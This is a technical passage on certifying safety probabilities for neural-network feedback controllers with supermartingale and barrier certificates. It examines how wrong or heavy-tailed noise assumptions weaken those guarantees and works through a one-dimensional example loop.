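# Distributional assumptions behind probabilistic safety guarantees for neural feedback loops

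## How a safety probability is certified for a neural feedback loop

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network computes the control input at each step. The network takes in the system's state, a list of numbers such as a drone's position, speed and tilt, and computes an input, such as the thrust of each rotor. The machine's physics determines the next state from the current state and the input, and the cycle repeats. Engineers often obtain such controllers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and reward until it scores well on average. A good average score is weak evidence that the controller avoids rare failures, such as flying a drone into a wall.

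The state also depends on a disturbance, which is anything that moves the system apart from the control and the modelled dynamics, such as a gust, a slipping wheel or an uneven motor. The next state is x' = f(x, π(x), w), where x is the present state, π the network, w the disturbance and f the model of the physics. Any proof about the loop has to assume something about w. One option is to allow every value of w in some range and require safety for all of them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, find that this requirement often leads to excessive conservatism, and note that engineers have a probability distribution for w in many systems, not just a range. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, add that worst-case reasoning can count trajectories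 whose probability is zero. The alternative is to give w a distribution, called the noise law, and prove that the loop behaves well with at least a stated probability.

"Behaving well" usually means satisfying the reach-avoid property, which requires the loop to enter a target set of states without first entering an unsafe set. For example, a delivery drone must reach the address without hitting a building on the way. Plain safety has no target and requires only that the loop stay out of the unsafe set, either forever or for a fixed number of steps.

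Computing the probability of such an event exactly is generally intractable, even for simple linear systems with noise, as Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) point out in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*. Simulation gives an estimate, but the estimate has sampling error and needs a great many runs when failures are rare. A certificate avoids both problems by proving a bound on the probability. It is a function that assigns a number to each state, and the bound follows from properties of the function that have been checked. The idea comes from the Lyapunov function of classical control theory, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory and so proves that a system settles down. Under random disturbances, the value generally can't be required to decrease at every step, because a gust may push it up, but it can be required to decrease on average. This reduces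 a claim about whole trajectories to a condition on single steps, as Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*.

### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, gave the first method that proves reach-avoid properties of general nonlinear loops over unlimited time. Fix the probability p < 1 that one hopes to prove, and write λ = 1/(1 − p). A reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions:

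1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state.
4. There is a number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε in every state outside the target set where V(x) ≤ λ. The expectation E averages over w under the noise law.

The last of these is the expected-decrease condition. For p = 0.99, the level λ is 100, so a trajectory that ends in an unsafe state has to raise V from at most 1 to at least 100, even though V decreases in expectation at every step. By the theorem, the loop has the reach-avoid property with probability at least p from every initial state, and this p is the certified probability.

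The proof rests on Ville's inequality, which applies to supermartingales that never go negative. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given its whole past, is no larger than its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a casino. If a supermartingale starts at M₀ and never goes negative, the probability that it ever reaches the level λ is at most M₀/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a hundred.

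To see why, suppose the gambler leaves when the fortune reaches λ, or after n rounds if it has not. No rule for leaving makes an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected fortune on leaving is at most M₀. It is also at least λ times the probability of having reached λ, because the fortune is at least λ in those cases and never negative in the others. Dividing by λ and letting n grow shows that the probability of ever reaching λ is at most M₀/λ. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, trace the whole family of stochastic barrier methods to this inequality, which Wu and colleagues call Doob's nonnegative supermartingale inequality.

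Now take a loop with a valid V and let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the states it passes through. Define a process M that follows V, so that Mₜ = V(xₜ), until one of two things happens. If V reaches λ, freeze M at λ from then on. If the loop enters the target set while V is still below λ, freeze M at 0. By the first two conditions M never goes negative and starts at 1 or less. As long as M is still moving, the loop is outside the target and V is below λ, so the expected-decrease condition applies and gives

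(1)  E[V(xₜ₊₁) | x₀, …, xₜ] = E[V(f(xₜ, π(xₜ), w))] ≤ V(xₜ) − ε.

The left-hand side is the average next value given the loop's whole history, and the middle is the average over one fresh disturbance drawn from the noise law. Freezing can only lower the next value, since it replaces V by 0 or cuts a value above λ down to λ. The expected next value of M is at most Mₜ − ε before M freezes and equals Mₜ afterward, so M is a nonnegative supermartingale.

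M eventually freezes with probability 1. It starts no higher than 1, cannot fall below 0, and decreases by at least ε on average at each step before it freezes, so the expected number of such steps is at most 1/ε. If M had a positive probability of never freezing, that expected number would be infinite.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches λ is at most M₀/λ ≤ 1/λ = 1 − p. In every other case, except for events of probability zero, M freezes at 0, which means that the loop has entered the target while V stayed below λ. Every unsafe state has V ≥ λ by the third condition, so with probability at least p the loop enters the target without visiting an unsafe state. The strict decrease ε only forces the loop into the target. With no target set and ε = 0, Žikelić and colleagues recover the older barrier functions that prove only safety.

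In the 2022 method, V is itself a neural network. A learner trains V together with the controller, and a verifier tries to prove the four conditions. The verifier lays a grid of spacing τ over a bounded state space and checks a stricter inequality, E[V(x')] < V(x) − τK, at the grid points. The constant K comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast f, π and V can change, and the margin τK covers the states between the grid points. The expectation of a neural network has no closed form, so the verifier divides the space of disturbances into cells, computes an upper bound on V(x') for each cell, and weights these bounds by the cells' probabilities. Points that fail the check go back to the learner as counterexamples. On three small control tasks, the method proved reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3% (a two-dimensional linear system), 92.1% (an inverted pendulum) and 90.4% (collision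 avoidance).

Higher probabilities are harder to certify because V must rise more steeply between the initial and the unsafe states, and a steep V needs a fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. They certified loops at a probability of 99.9999%, for which V has to rise from 1 to a million but its natural logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. Later neural certificates keep the same pattern of conditions. Neustroev and colleagues extended it to continuous time, and Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, built the conditions into the training loss, so that a loss of zero is already a proof.

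### Safety over a fixed number of steps

If a loop has an additive Gaussian disturbance, every state has some chance of jumping out of any bounded safe set at the next step. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the probability of staying safe forever is then zero. For such a loop, it makes sense to ask instead whether it stays safe for a finite number of steps, N.

A barrier function answers it with a weaker condition. Let B be a function of the state that is nowhere negative and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and suppose that in every safe state

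E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + c

for some constant c ≥ 0. The value may now rise on average, by no more than c a step. The probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps is then at most B(x₀) + cN. Ville's inequality proves this too. Stop the loop when it becomes unsafe, and consider B(xₖ) + c(N − k), the barrier value plus an allowance for the steps that remain. The allowance shrinks by c at each step, which cancels the permitted rise, so the sum is a nonnegative supermartingale. It starts at B(x₀) + cN and stands at 1 or more when the loop fails. Set λ = 1.

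*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) derives this bound from Harold Kushner's earlier work on stochastic stability. It also derives a sharper bound for loops that tend to move back towards safety. If E[B(x')] ≤ B(x)/α + c, with α > 1 and αc/(α − 1) ≤ 1, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − B(x₀))(1 − c)ᴺ.

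Bounds of this kind can be far from the true probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian tested several barriers on a one-dimensional random walk with Gaussian steps of standard deviation 0.1, a start within 0.25 of the origin and a safe set from −1 to 1. The true probability of staying safe over ten steps is 0.9884. The best polynomial barrier, of degree 16, certified 0.8386, only slightly more than the 0.8275 certified with degree 4. A neural barrier certified 0.802. The gap comes mostly from c, which must be large enough for the worst safe state but is added at every step, wherever the loop is. In the extreme case, B equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. From the edge of the safe set, the next step leaves the set about half the time, so c is about one half. Over ten steps, these terms add up to far more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

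The other established method replaces the loop with a Markov chain, a system that moves at random among finitely many states. It divides the safe set into cells and computes, for each pair of cells, the smallest and largest probability of moving from a point in the first to the second. Working backwards from step N, it then computes an upper bound on each cell's probability of failure in the remaining steps, using the transition probabilities within those intervals that make failure most likely. On the same random walk, cells of width 0.1 gave a safety probability of 0.751, worse than the polynomial barriers, and cells of width 0.02 gave 0.975. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bound converges to the true probability as the cells shrink, which barrier functions do not guarantee. The drawback is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Both methods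 make the same assumptions about noise, since every transition probability in the chain is an integral over the same noise distribution.

### Where the assumptions enter

All these results are theorems about a model. Giacobbe and colleagues stress that when the deployed environment deviates from the model, the certificate may no longer satisfy its conditions, and the guarantee can then fail. The proof above uses five assumptions about the disturbance, most of them in line (1).

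The method assumes that the noise distribution is known. Žikelić and colleagues take this distribution as an input to their algorithm, and the expectation in line (1) is computed under it. The verifier also uses it to calculate every cell probability that it multiplies. Some methods use samples of the disturbance instead, which adds a statistical qualification to the result.

The equality in line (1) relies on independence. The left-hand side averages over the next disturbance given the history, while the middle expression averages over a fresh draw that ignores the history. The two agree if the history carries no information about the next disturbance. Wu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues formally assume that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members. This implies the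 Markov property, that given the present state, the past carries no further information about the future. V depends only on the present state, so it has the same value in a lull as in the middle of a storm if the state is the same in both. The proof needs only that the left-hand side of line (1) be no larger than the right-hand side, which can hold without independence, but a verifier that works with a single noise law cannot check this.

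Stationarity is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the formula. The verifier checks the expected-decrease condition once, and the proof then applies it at every step. This is valid if the disturbances have the same distribution at every step, which is the "identically distributed" half of i.i.d. A certificate that changes with time does not by itself remove the assumption. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) allows a different function at each step, which tightens the bound, but still assumes i.i.d. disturbances.

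If the noise distribution has heavy enough tails and V grows fast enough, the average of V over the next state is infinite and no expected-decrease condition can hold. A continuous V on a closed and bounded state space has a maximum, which prevents this, but then the loop must never leave that space. Cao and colleagues point out that many systems have no bounded set that the loop is sure to stay in. They add that without such a set, the expectation in the fourth condition is ill-defined, because V has no value at some of the possible next states. They therefore extend V beyond the set where it is defined, with values of at least λ, which amounts to treating everything outside as unsafe.

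Assumptions about tails are often made to simplify computation. Badings and colleagues require a bounded disturbance space so that they can divide it into finitely many cells. Žikelić and colleagues allow unbounded noise only if its components are independent. Santoyo and colleagues use polynomial barriers and compute the expectation from the moments of the Gaussian (the averages of w², w⁴ and so on), so a barrier of higher degree requires higher moments. Mazouz and colleagues require a moment generating function in closed form. This excludes heavy-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate, because they have no finite moment generating function.

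The last assumption is about how the disturbance enters the dynamics. In x' = f(x, π(x), w), the noise law is the same for every state and control input, and in many models w is just added. The mathematics also allows disturbances that depend on the state. Santoyo and colleagues multiply the noise by a function of the state, and Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that slips more often on the steep part of a hill. Both are still Markov processes, and a certificate can cover them if the model includes this dependence and describes it correctly.

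### The example loop

A loop simple enough to solve by hand makes these assumptions concrete. Take a system whose state is one number, say the sideways drift of a vehicle from its lane, with dynamics x' = x + u + w, and a network that has learned to output u = −0.2x. The closed loop is

x' = 0.8x + w.

In the example loop, the disturbance w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, independent from step to step. The loop starts at 0 and runs for 100 steps. It has a baseline certificate for each of two safe limits.

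With the limit at 0.75, the loop fails if |x| reaches 0.75 at any of the 100 steps. After k steps the state is a weighted sum of k independent disturbances, so its variance is 0.01 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …) with k terms. This is at most 0.01/0.36 = 0.0278, so the standard deviation is at most 0.167 and the limit is at least 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian variable is that far from its mean, in either direction, with probability 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. Summing this over 100 steps bounds the probability of failure at 0.068%.

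The sum is a certificate in the same sense as before. Let S(x, k) be the expected number of steps, from step k to the end, that a loop in state x at step k spends beyond the limit. S is never negative, it is at least 1 in an unsafe state, and its expected next value is no larger than its current value. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then bounds the failure probability by S(0, 0), which is at most 0.068%. This is close to the true failure probability under the assumed law, which is a little above 0.05%. Most of the gap arises because a single excursion can last several steps and the sum counts each of them.

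Now move the limit out to 3 and use the barrier B(x) = x²/9, which is 0 at the start and 1 at the limit. The noise has mean 0 and variance 0.01, so

E[B(x')] = (0.64x² + 0.01)/9 = 0.64 B(x) + 0.00111 ≤ B(x) + 0.00111.

With c = 0.00111 and N = 100, the failure bound is 11.1%. The sharper formula of Santoyo and colleagues, with α = 1/0.64, lowers it only to 10.5%. The limit is now 18 standard deviations out, however, and adding up the Gaussian tail probabilities as before gives a bound below 10⁻⁶⁹. The barrier bound is loose because a quadratic B uses only the mean and variance of the noise. The 11.1% bound must therefore hold for every noise distribution with that mean and variance, including distributions with rare and very large jumps.

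A tight bound and a loose one respond differently to a false assumption. The bound of 0.068% has almost no slack, so a small error in the noise law can make it false. The bound of 11.1% says little about the loop, but the true failure probability can grow by many orders of magnitude before it overtakes the certified one. The two certificates also draw on different parts of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Limit 0.75, tail probabilities added up | Limit 3, barrier x²/9 |
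|---|---|---|
| Known law | Gaussian shape, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | Mean 0 and variance 0.01 |
| Independence | Variances add, which keeps the state's standard deviation below 0.167 | Given the past, w still has mean 0 and variance 0.01 |
| Stationarity | Standard deviation 0.1 at all 100 steps | One value of c for all 100 steps |
| Tails | Gaussian probability of 4.5 standard deviations | Finite variance |
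| Noise unaffected by the state | Same law near the limit as near 0 | Mean 0 and variance 0.01 at every x inside the limit |

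## How errors in the assumed noise law grow over many steps

A noise law fitted to data or copied from a data sheet is never exactly right. Suppose the disturbances are independent and follow the same law at every step, as the proof assumes, but the true law differs slightly from the assumed one. The resulting error in the certified probability depends on how one measures the difference between the two laws and on how much margin the certificate leaves.

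### Coupling two copies of the loop

The total variation distance between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Let e be the distance between the assumed and the true noise law. If e = 0.01, the probabilities of any event at a single step, such as a gust above 3 m/s, differ by at most one percentage point between the two laws.

To compare the two laws over N steps, we run two copies of the loop from the same start, one under each law, and pair their disturbances so that they agree as often as possible. The region under both probability density curves has area 1 − e. At each step, with probability 1 − e, we pick a point uniformly at random from this region and give its disturbance value to both copies. Otherwise, we draw each copy's value from the region under its own curve and above the other. Each copy's disturbances, taken alone, then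 follow its own law exactly, and the two values differ with probability e at each step.

While the pairs agree, both copies pass through the same states, because they share the controller and the physics. All N pairs agree with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. The probabilities that the two copies give to any event in the first N steps therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ ≤ Ne.

In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound for Markov chains in general and show that no smaller bound holds in every case. In their example, one chain never enters a certain state and the other jumps there with probability e at each step. The same can happen in a feedback loop if the assumed law rules out gusts strong enough to cause a crash and the true law gives them probability e at each step. The failure probability over N steps is then 0 under the assumed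 law and 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ under the true one.

The bound works well over short horizons. Bian and Abate apply it to a weather model, replacing continuous humidity with 1,000 discrete levels, with e = 0.001. The simplified model gives a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days within three days, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003, and the exact probability is 0.365845. But a controller that acts 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour, so e must be below 3 × 10⁻⁹ to keep the error in the hourly failure probability under 0.1%. No realistic amount of data is enough to estimate a noise law that accurately.

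Over an unlimited horizon the bound is 1 for every positive e. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, show that this is a real effect, with three states whose transition probabilities differ as little as one likes and from which a chain reaches its goal with probability 0, ½ and 1. They also give a better bound for runs that end. Two copies can only come apart while the run lasts, so the probability that they do is at most e times the expected number of steps. A reach-avoid supermartingale with margin ε in its expected-decrease condition limits that number to 1/ε. If the certified probability is p, the failure probability under the true law is therefore at most

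1 − p + e/ε.

For p = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and e = 0.0001, this adds half a percentage point to a certified failure probability of 1%, however long the loop runs.

Errors also accumulate when a verifier replaces the loop with a finite Markov chain, because each cell's transition probabilities only approximate those of the points in it. In *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, Soudjani and Abate (2015) studied a system that has the same factor of 0.8 and the same noise as the example loop, and that must stay between 0 and 1 for ten steps. With cells 0.00007 wide, they bounded the error in the safety probability by 0.014 when working backwards from the last step, and by 0.056 when working forwards from the first. The two computed probabilities differed by only about 10⁻⁶, which suggests that both bounds are very pessimistic. The backward bound grows linearly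 with the number of steps and would be 0.14 at 100 steps, but the forward bound grows by a factor of about 1.25 per step and would pass 1 at step 23.

The same coupling appears in recent work on learned controllers. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to safety filters built on inexact models. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also uses total variation to bound how far a policy's value can shift when a simulator's transition probabilities are wrong.

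### A misjudged standard deviation

In the example loop with its limit at 0.75, the certified failure probability is 0.068%. If the true noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.11, 10% more than assumed, the state's standard deviation rises from 0.167 to 0.183, and the limit is 4.1 standard deviations from the mean instead of 4.5. The tail probabilities then sum to 0.43%. With a true noise standard deviation of 0.12, they sum to 1.8%. As before, the sum slightly overstates the failure probability, but in both cases the true value is several times the certified one, so the certificate is false.

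This sensitivity comes from the Gaussian tails and increases as failures get rarer. For a limit at six standard deviations, the same 10% error multiplies the tail probability by 25.

The coupling bound is too loose to be useful here. The total variation distance e between Gaussians with standard deviations 0.1 and 0.11 is about 0.046, so Ne = 4.6, and the sharper form 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ is 0.99. The bound would add no more than another 0.068% only if the standard deviation were known to about one part in 70,000.

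A better proof of the coupling bound would make little difference here, because the bound has to cover every event, and the two laws disagree strongly about some of them. For example, the probability that the squares of the 100 disturbances add up to more than 1.1 is 23% under the assumed law and 73% under the true one. The exact total variation distance between the two laws of a 100-step run is about 0.50. By a result of Bian and Abate, an ideal observer who sees one run and guesses which of the two laws produced it would be right 75% of the time. Yet the probability of leaving the safe set, the one event that matters, changes by less than half a percentage point. A useful bound has to take that event into account, and the natural way to find such a bound is to use the certificate.

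*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) shows how a misjudged noise level changes a failure bound in continuous time, where the diffusion coefficient plays the role of the standard deviation. The barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, and a loop that starts where h exceeds a level μ fails with probability at most exp(−bμ), where the constant b depends on the controller and the noise. If the true diffusion coefficient is a times the assumed one, the bound becomes exp(−bμ/a²), under a further condition on the curvature of h. In one example, a state has to stay above 1 with a control input no larger than 1 and a diffusion coefficient of 0.1, and the certified safety probability is 0.862. At a = 0.9, the failure bound falls from 13.8% to 8.7%.

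The result only covers a ≤ 1, where the noise is no stronger than assumed and the error is harmless. In that example, though, h is a straight line near the boundary, so the curvature condition holds trivially and the same steps work for a > 1. The formula turns a failure bound q into q^(1/a²). A 10% error (a = 1.1) therefore raises a bound of 13.8% only to 19.5%, but makes a bound of one in a million eleven times larger.

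### Using the certificate's margin

Total variation distance measures how often two disturbances differ but ignores how far apart they are. It is 1 between a continuous law and the same law rounded to the nearest millimetre per second, although the rounding has little effect on a drone. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the disturbances are. If each law is a heap of sand spread along the axis of possible disturbances, with equal amounts of sand in both, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. Rounding moves each grain by at most half a millimetre per second, so the Wasserstein distance is no larger than that. For Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.11, the sand travels least when the narrower heap is stretched by 10%, which moves it 0.008 on average.

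Whether an approximate model converges to the true one can depend on the distance used to compare them. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, studied how much a controller loses when it sees the state only through noisy measurements and relies on an approximate model. When they replaced a continuous state with finer and finer grids, the approximate transition law converged to the true one in Wasserstein distance, with an explicit rate for the loss, but not in total variation. Their results concern average costs, not safety probabilities, but replacing total variation with Wasserstein distance is also useful for safety certificates.

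Suppose that changing the disturbance by one unit changes the certificate's next value V(f(x, π(x), w)) by at most K, whatever the state. (This K is separate from the constant in the verifier's grid margin.) If the true law is within Wasserstein distance r of the assumed one, pair the disturbances as the cheapest transport of sand does. Paired disturbances are r apart on average at most, so the expected next values of V differ by at most Kr. The expected-decrease condition then gives, under the true law,

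E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε + Kr = V(x) − (ε − Kr).

The other three conditions on V do not involve the disturbance, so if ε > Kr, V is still a reach-avoid supermartingale, with a smaller margin and the same p. The certified probability is therefore unchanged over any horizon. This step uses the standard Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality, and *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) has a short proof of it. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adds that widening the tolerated distance from r to s raises the worst-case expectation by at most K(s − r), so an engineer can add protection in small steps.

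The argument also works when the error in the law is measured in total variation. The proof in the previous section caps V at λ = 1/(1 − p), and an error of e shifts the expectation of a function between 0 and λ by at most λe. The certificate therefore stays valid if its margin ε is above λe. With p = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and e = 0.0001, as above, λe is 0.01, so the guarantee stays at 99%, whereas counting steps lowered it by half a percentage point.

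This protection requires a margin of known size. The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues requires only that ε be positive, so the engineer has to set the verifier to check for a specific margin. This margin must be in addition to the one that covers the gaps between grid points.

The size of the margin is also limited. A run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average, so ε cannot exceed 1/T, where T is the expected length of the run. V must also rise to λ at the unsafe states. Take a drone that starts 10 m from an obstacle and runs for 50 steps on average, with a disturbance that shifts its position directly. For p = 0.99, V must rise by 99 over those 10 m, so K is at least 9.9 per metre, while ε is at most 0.02. The tolerated r is then at most 2 mm. For p = 0.9999, it is at most 0.02 mm. The margin argument is therefore of little use at high certified probabilities, as the coupling bound is over long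 horizons.

Varying the margin across states can loosen this limit, because the margin at a state only has to exceed r times the steepness of V among the next states the loop can reach from there. A certificate may therefore have a large margin where it is steep and a small one where it is flat. A smaller state space also helps. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a quadratic certificate by an expression proportional to the radius of the state space.

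If Kr exceeds ε, V may rise by Kr − ε a step on average, as in a finite-horizon barrier function, and the probability of failure within N steps is at most (V(x₀) + N(Kr − ε))/λ. For V(x₀) = 1, λ = 100 and an excess of 0.001 a step, the bound rises from 1% at the start to 2% after 1,000 steps. However, the certificate no longer gives a useful bound over unlimited time. The time-invariant certificate of Mazouz and colleagues likewise gives an infinite-horizon bound only if its allowed rise is zero.

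A stricter safety requirement can also allow for error in the assumed noise law. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) samples from one nominal law but tightens the failure threshold by an amount computed from a Lipschitz constant, so it certifies safety for every law within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. Other methods optimise the controller against the worst law in such a set, a problem that *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) analyses.

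When the form of the law is known and only a number in it is uncertain, a distance between laws is a coarse way to describe the uncertainty. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats the unknown number as an extra state coordinate that never changes. A certificate on the enlarged state must satisfy its conditions for every value of that coordinate, so it proves the bound for a whole range of noise levels. In the paper's running example, one unknown parameter shifts the next state and another scales a uniform disturbance. The algorithms require polynomial dynamics and were tested on random walks, so the method cannot yet handle neural controllers.

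### Errors in one part of the state space

The bounds so far allow the same error in every state, but the model may be wrong only in a region the loop seldom visits. *A Doeblin-Anchored Contrastive Chart for Learning Markov Transition Kernels* (2026) gives a version of the coupling bound that weights each state's error by how often the process visits it.

An existing certificate can still give a guarantee when nothing is known about the error except where it occurs. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) assumes that the dynamics may have changed arbitrarily within a known region, for example because someone spilled water on a warehouse floor. If V is at least m throughout the region, with m ≥ 1, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever entering it by 1/m. Treating the whole region as unsafe therefore leaves a certified probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − 1/m. In the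 paper's example, a robot crosses from one room to another with a certified probability of 0.88, which falls to 0.70 under the same certificate when a neighbouring room becomes unsafe. Calculating the new probability took about a thousandth of the computation needed for full recertification. If V falls below 1 anywhere in the region, the old certificate gives no guarantee for arbitrary changes there.

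### Whether a loose bound protects

With its limit at 3, the example loop has a far looser certificate, which can absorb the errors that made the tight one false:

| True standard deviation | Limit 0.75, tail probabilities added up | Limit 3, barrier x²/9 recomputed | Limit 3, tail probabilities added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (as assumed) | 0.068% | 11.1% | below 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| 0.11 | 0.43% | 13.4% | below 10⁻⁵⁷ |
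| 0.12 | 1.8% | 16.0% | below 10⁻⁴⁸ |

If the true standard deviation is 0.11, the barrier's condition fails near x = 0, where the expected rise is 0.00134 and the proof allows only 0.00111. The proof is then invalid, but its conclusion is still true. If the noise is Gaussian, its standard deviation could reach 0.55, more than five times the assumed value, before the sum of the tail probabilities came close to 11.1%.

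This gap is a poor safety factor because an engineer rarely knows how large it is. Measuring it for a real neural feedback loop requires the true failure probability, and engineers use a certificate because they don't know that probability. The gap also shrinks as verifiers improve. On the random walk of Laurenti and Lahijanian, for example, finer cells removed most of the protection that the coarse ones had given.

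The barrier x²/9 gives a loose bound only for some noise laws. If the disturbance is zero at most steps and jumps by 3 in either direction with a total probability of 0.00134, its standard deviation is again 0.11, but the loop fails within 100 steps with probability 12.6%, more than the certified 11.1%. The apparent slack under Gaussian noise is needed to cover laws of this kind, so it cannot also cover an error in the variance.

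Allowing for error in the standard deviation is more dependable. An engineer who trusts the value of 0.1 to within 20% can compute the certificate with 0.12 instead, and the result also holds for every smaller value. This raises the certified failure probability from 11.1% to 16.0% when the limit is 3, and multiplies that probability by 26 when the limit is 0.75.

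## Light and heavy tails

Two noise distributions can assign similar probabilities to ordinary disturbances but very different ones to extreme disturbances. The noise in the example loop is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. A Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, is also bell-shaped, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. With ν degrees of freedom, doubling a large distance divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2^ν. A disturbance larger than 0.2 has a probability of 4.6% under the Gaussian and 4.1% under the Student-t distribution. For a disturbance larger than 0.75, the probability is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the Gaussian and 0.099%, or about once in a thousand steps, under the Student-t distribution.

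Heavy tails can invalidate a certificate in two ways. The inequality behind the proof may require a certain average to be finite when it is infinite, so the method does not apply. Or the inequality may apply, but the proof uses tail probabilities that are far too small.

### What each inequality requires

Markov's inequality is the simplest of these bounds. A nonnegative quantity with mean m reaches the level a with probability at most m/a. Ville's inequality extends this bound to every step of a run. Both require only a finite mean.

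Most inequalities sharper than Markov's come from applying Markov's inequality to a faster-growing function of the random variable. Chebyshev's inequality applies it to the squared distance from the mean, and Azuma's and Freedman's inequalities apply it to an exponential. A faster-growing function gives a smaller bound on large deviations, but its mean is finite only if the tails are light enough.

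| Inequality | Requirement | Bound for a deviation of size r | Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, Ville | Finite mean of the certificate's next value | Inversely proportional to the certificate's value at r | Applies if the certificate grows like x², but not like x⁴ |
| Chebyshev, Cantelli | Finite variance | Falls like 1/r² | Applies |
| Azuma | Steps of bounded size | Falls like exp(−r²/C), where C grows with the number of steps | Does not apply |
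| Freedman | Steps bounded in the harmful direction, and bounded variance given the past | Falls faster than exponentially | Does not apply |
| Moment generating function | Sub-Gaussian noise | Falls like exp(−r²/2σ²) | Does not apply |

Heavy tails limit the choice of barrier function. A Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom has finite moments only of order below ν. With ν = 3, a quadratic barrier has a finite expectation, but polynomial barriers of degree 4 or higher do not. The polynomial barriers of degree 4 and 16 that Laurenti and Lahijanian tested under Gaussian noise would therefore give no bound under this noise.

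A proof that uses only the mean and variance requires a wide safety margin when the target probability is high. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, studied controllers that keep a function h, positive in the safe set, from falling below a fixed fraction of its present value, with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. If only the mean and variance of the next value are known, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, requires the mean to lie √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above that threshold. Keeping the failure probability to 1% over 20 steps requires δ of about 0.0005, so the mean must be 45 standard deviations above the threshold. If the next value were Gaussian, 3.3 would be enough. In a simulated corridor one metre wide, even with δ as large as 0.1, the Cantelli condition had no solution once the standard deviation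 of the noise reached 0.16 m.

Freedman's inequality gives much smaller bounds if no single step can do too much harm. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, applied it to barrier functions. Their h is also positive in the safe set, and its expected value may fall by at most c per step. They assume that h never lands more than δ below its expected next value, where δ is now a distance, and that its variance given the past is at most σ². Write λ = h(x₀) − cN for the starting value less the permitted decline over N steps, and set a = λ/δ and s = σ²N/δ². The probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is then at most

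(s/(a + s))^(a + s) · e^a.

For example, suppose h never exceeds 10, λ = 5, N = 100, σ = 0.1 and δ = 1. Ville's inequality bounds the failure probability at 50%, and Freedman's bounds it at 0.32%. If a single step can take h up to 10 below its expected value (δ = 10) and the variance stays the same, Freedman's bound rises to 22%. For noise with unbounded tails, δ is infinite whenever h has no lower limit, and Freedman's bound no longer applies.

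Freedman's inequality also allows h to have no upper bound, as when h is the distance to an obstacle. Ville's inequality requires a process that never goes negative, so h must be bounded above. Cosner and colleagues used the distance to an obstacle as h for a simulated walking robot and compared their bound with 5,000 trials. They also note that the guarantee still holds if the noise distribution changes, provided δ and σ² stay within their limits. All the noise in their simulations had bounded support. It was uniform for the robot, and uniform, truncated Gaussian or two-valued in a one-dimensional test.

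### Reachable sets under sub-Gaussian noise

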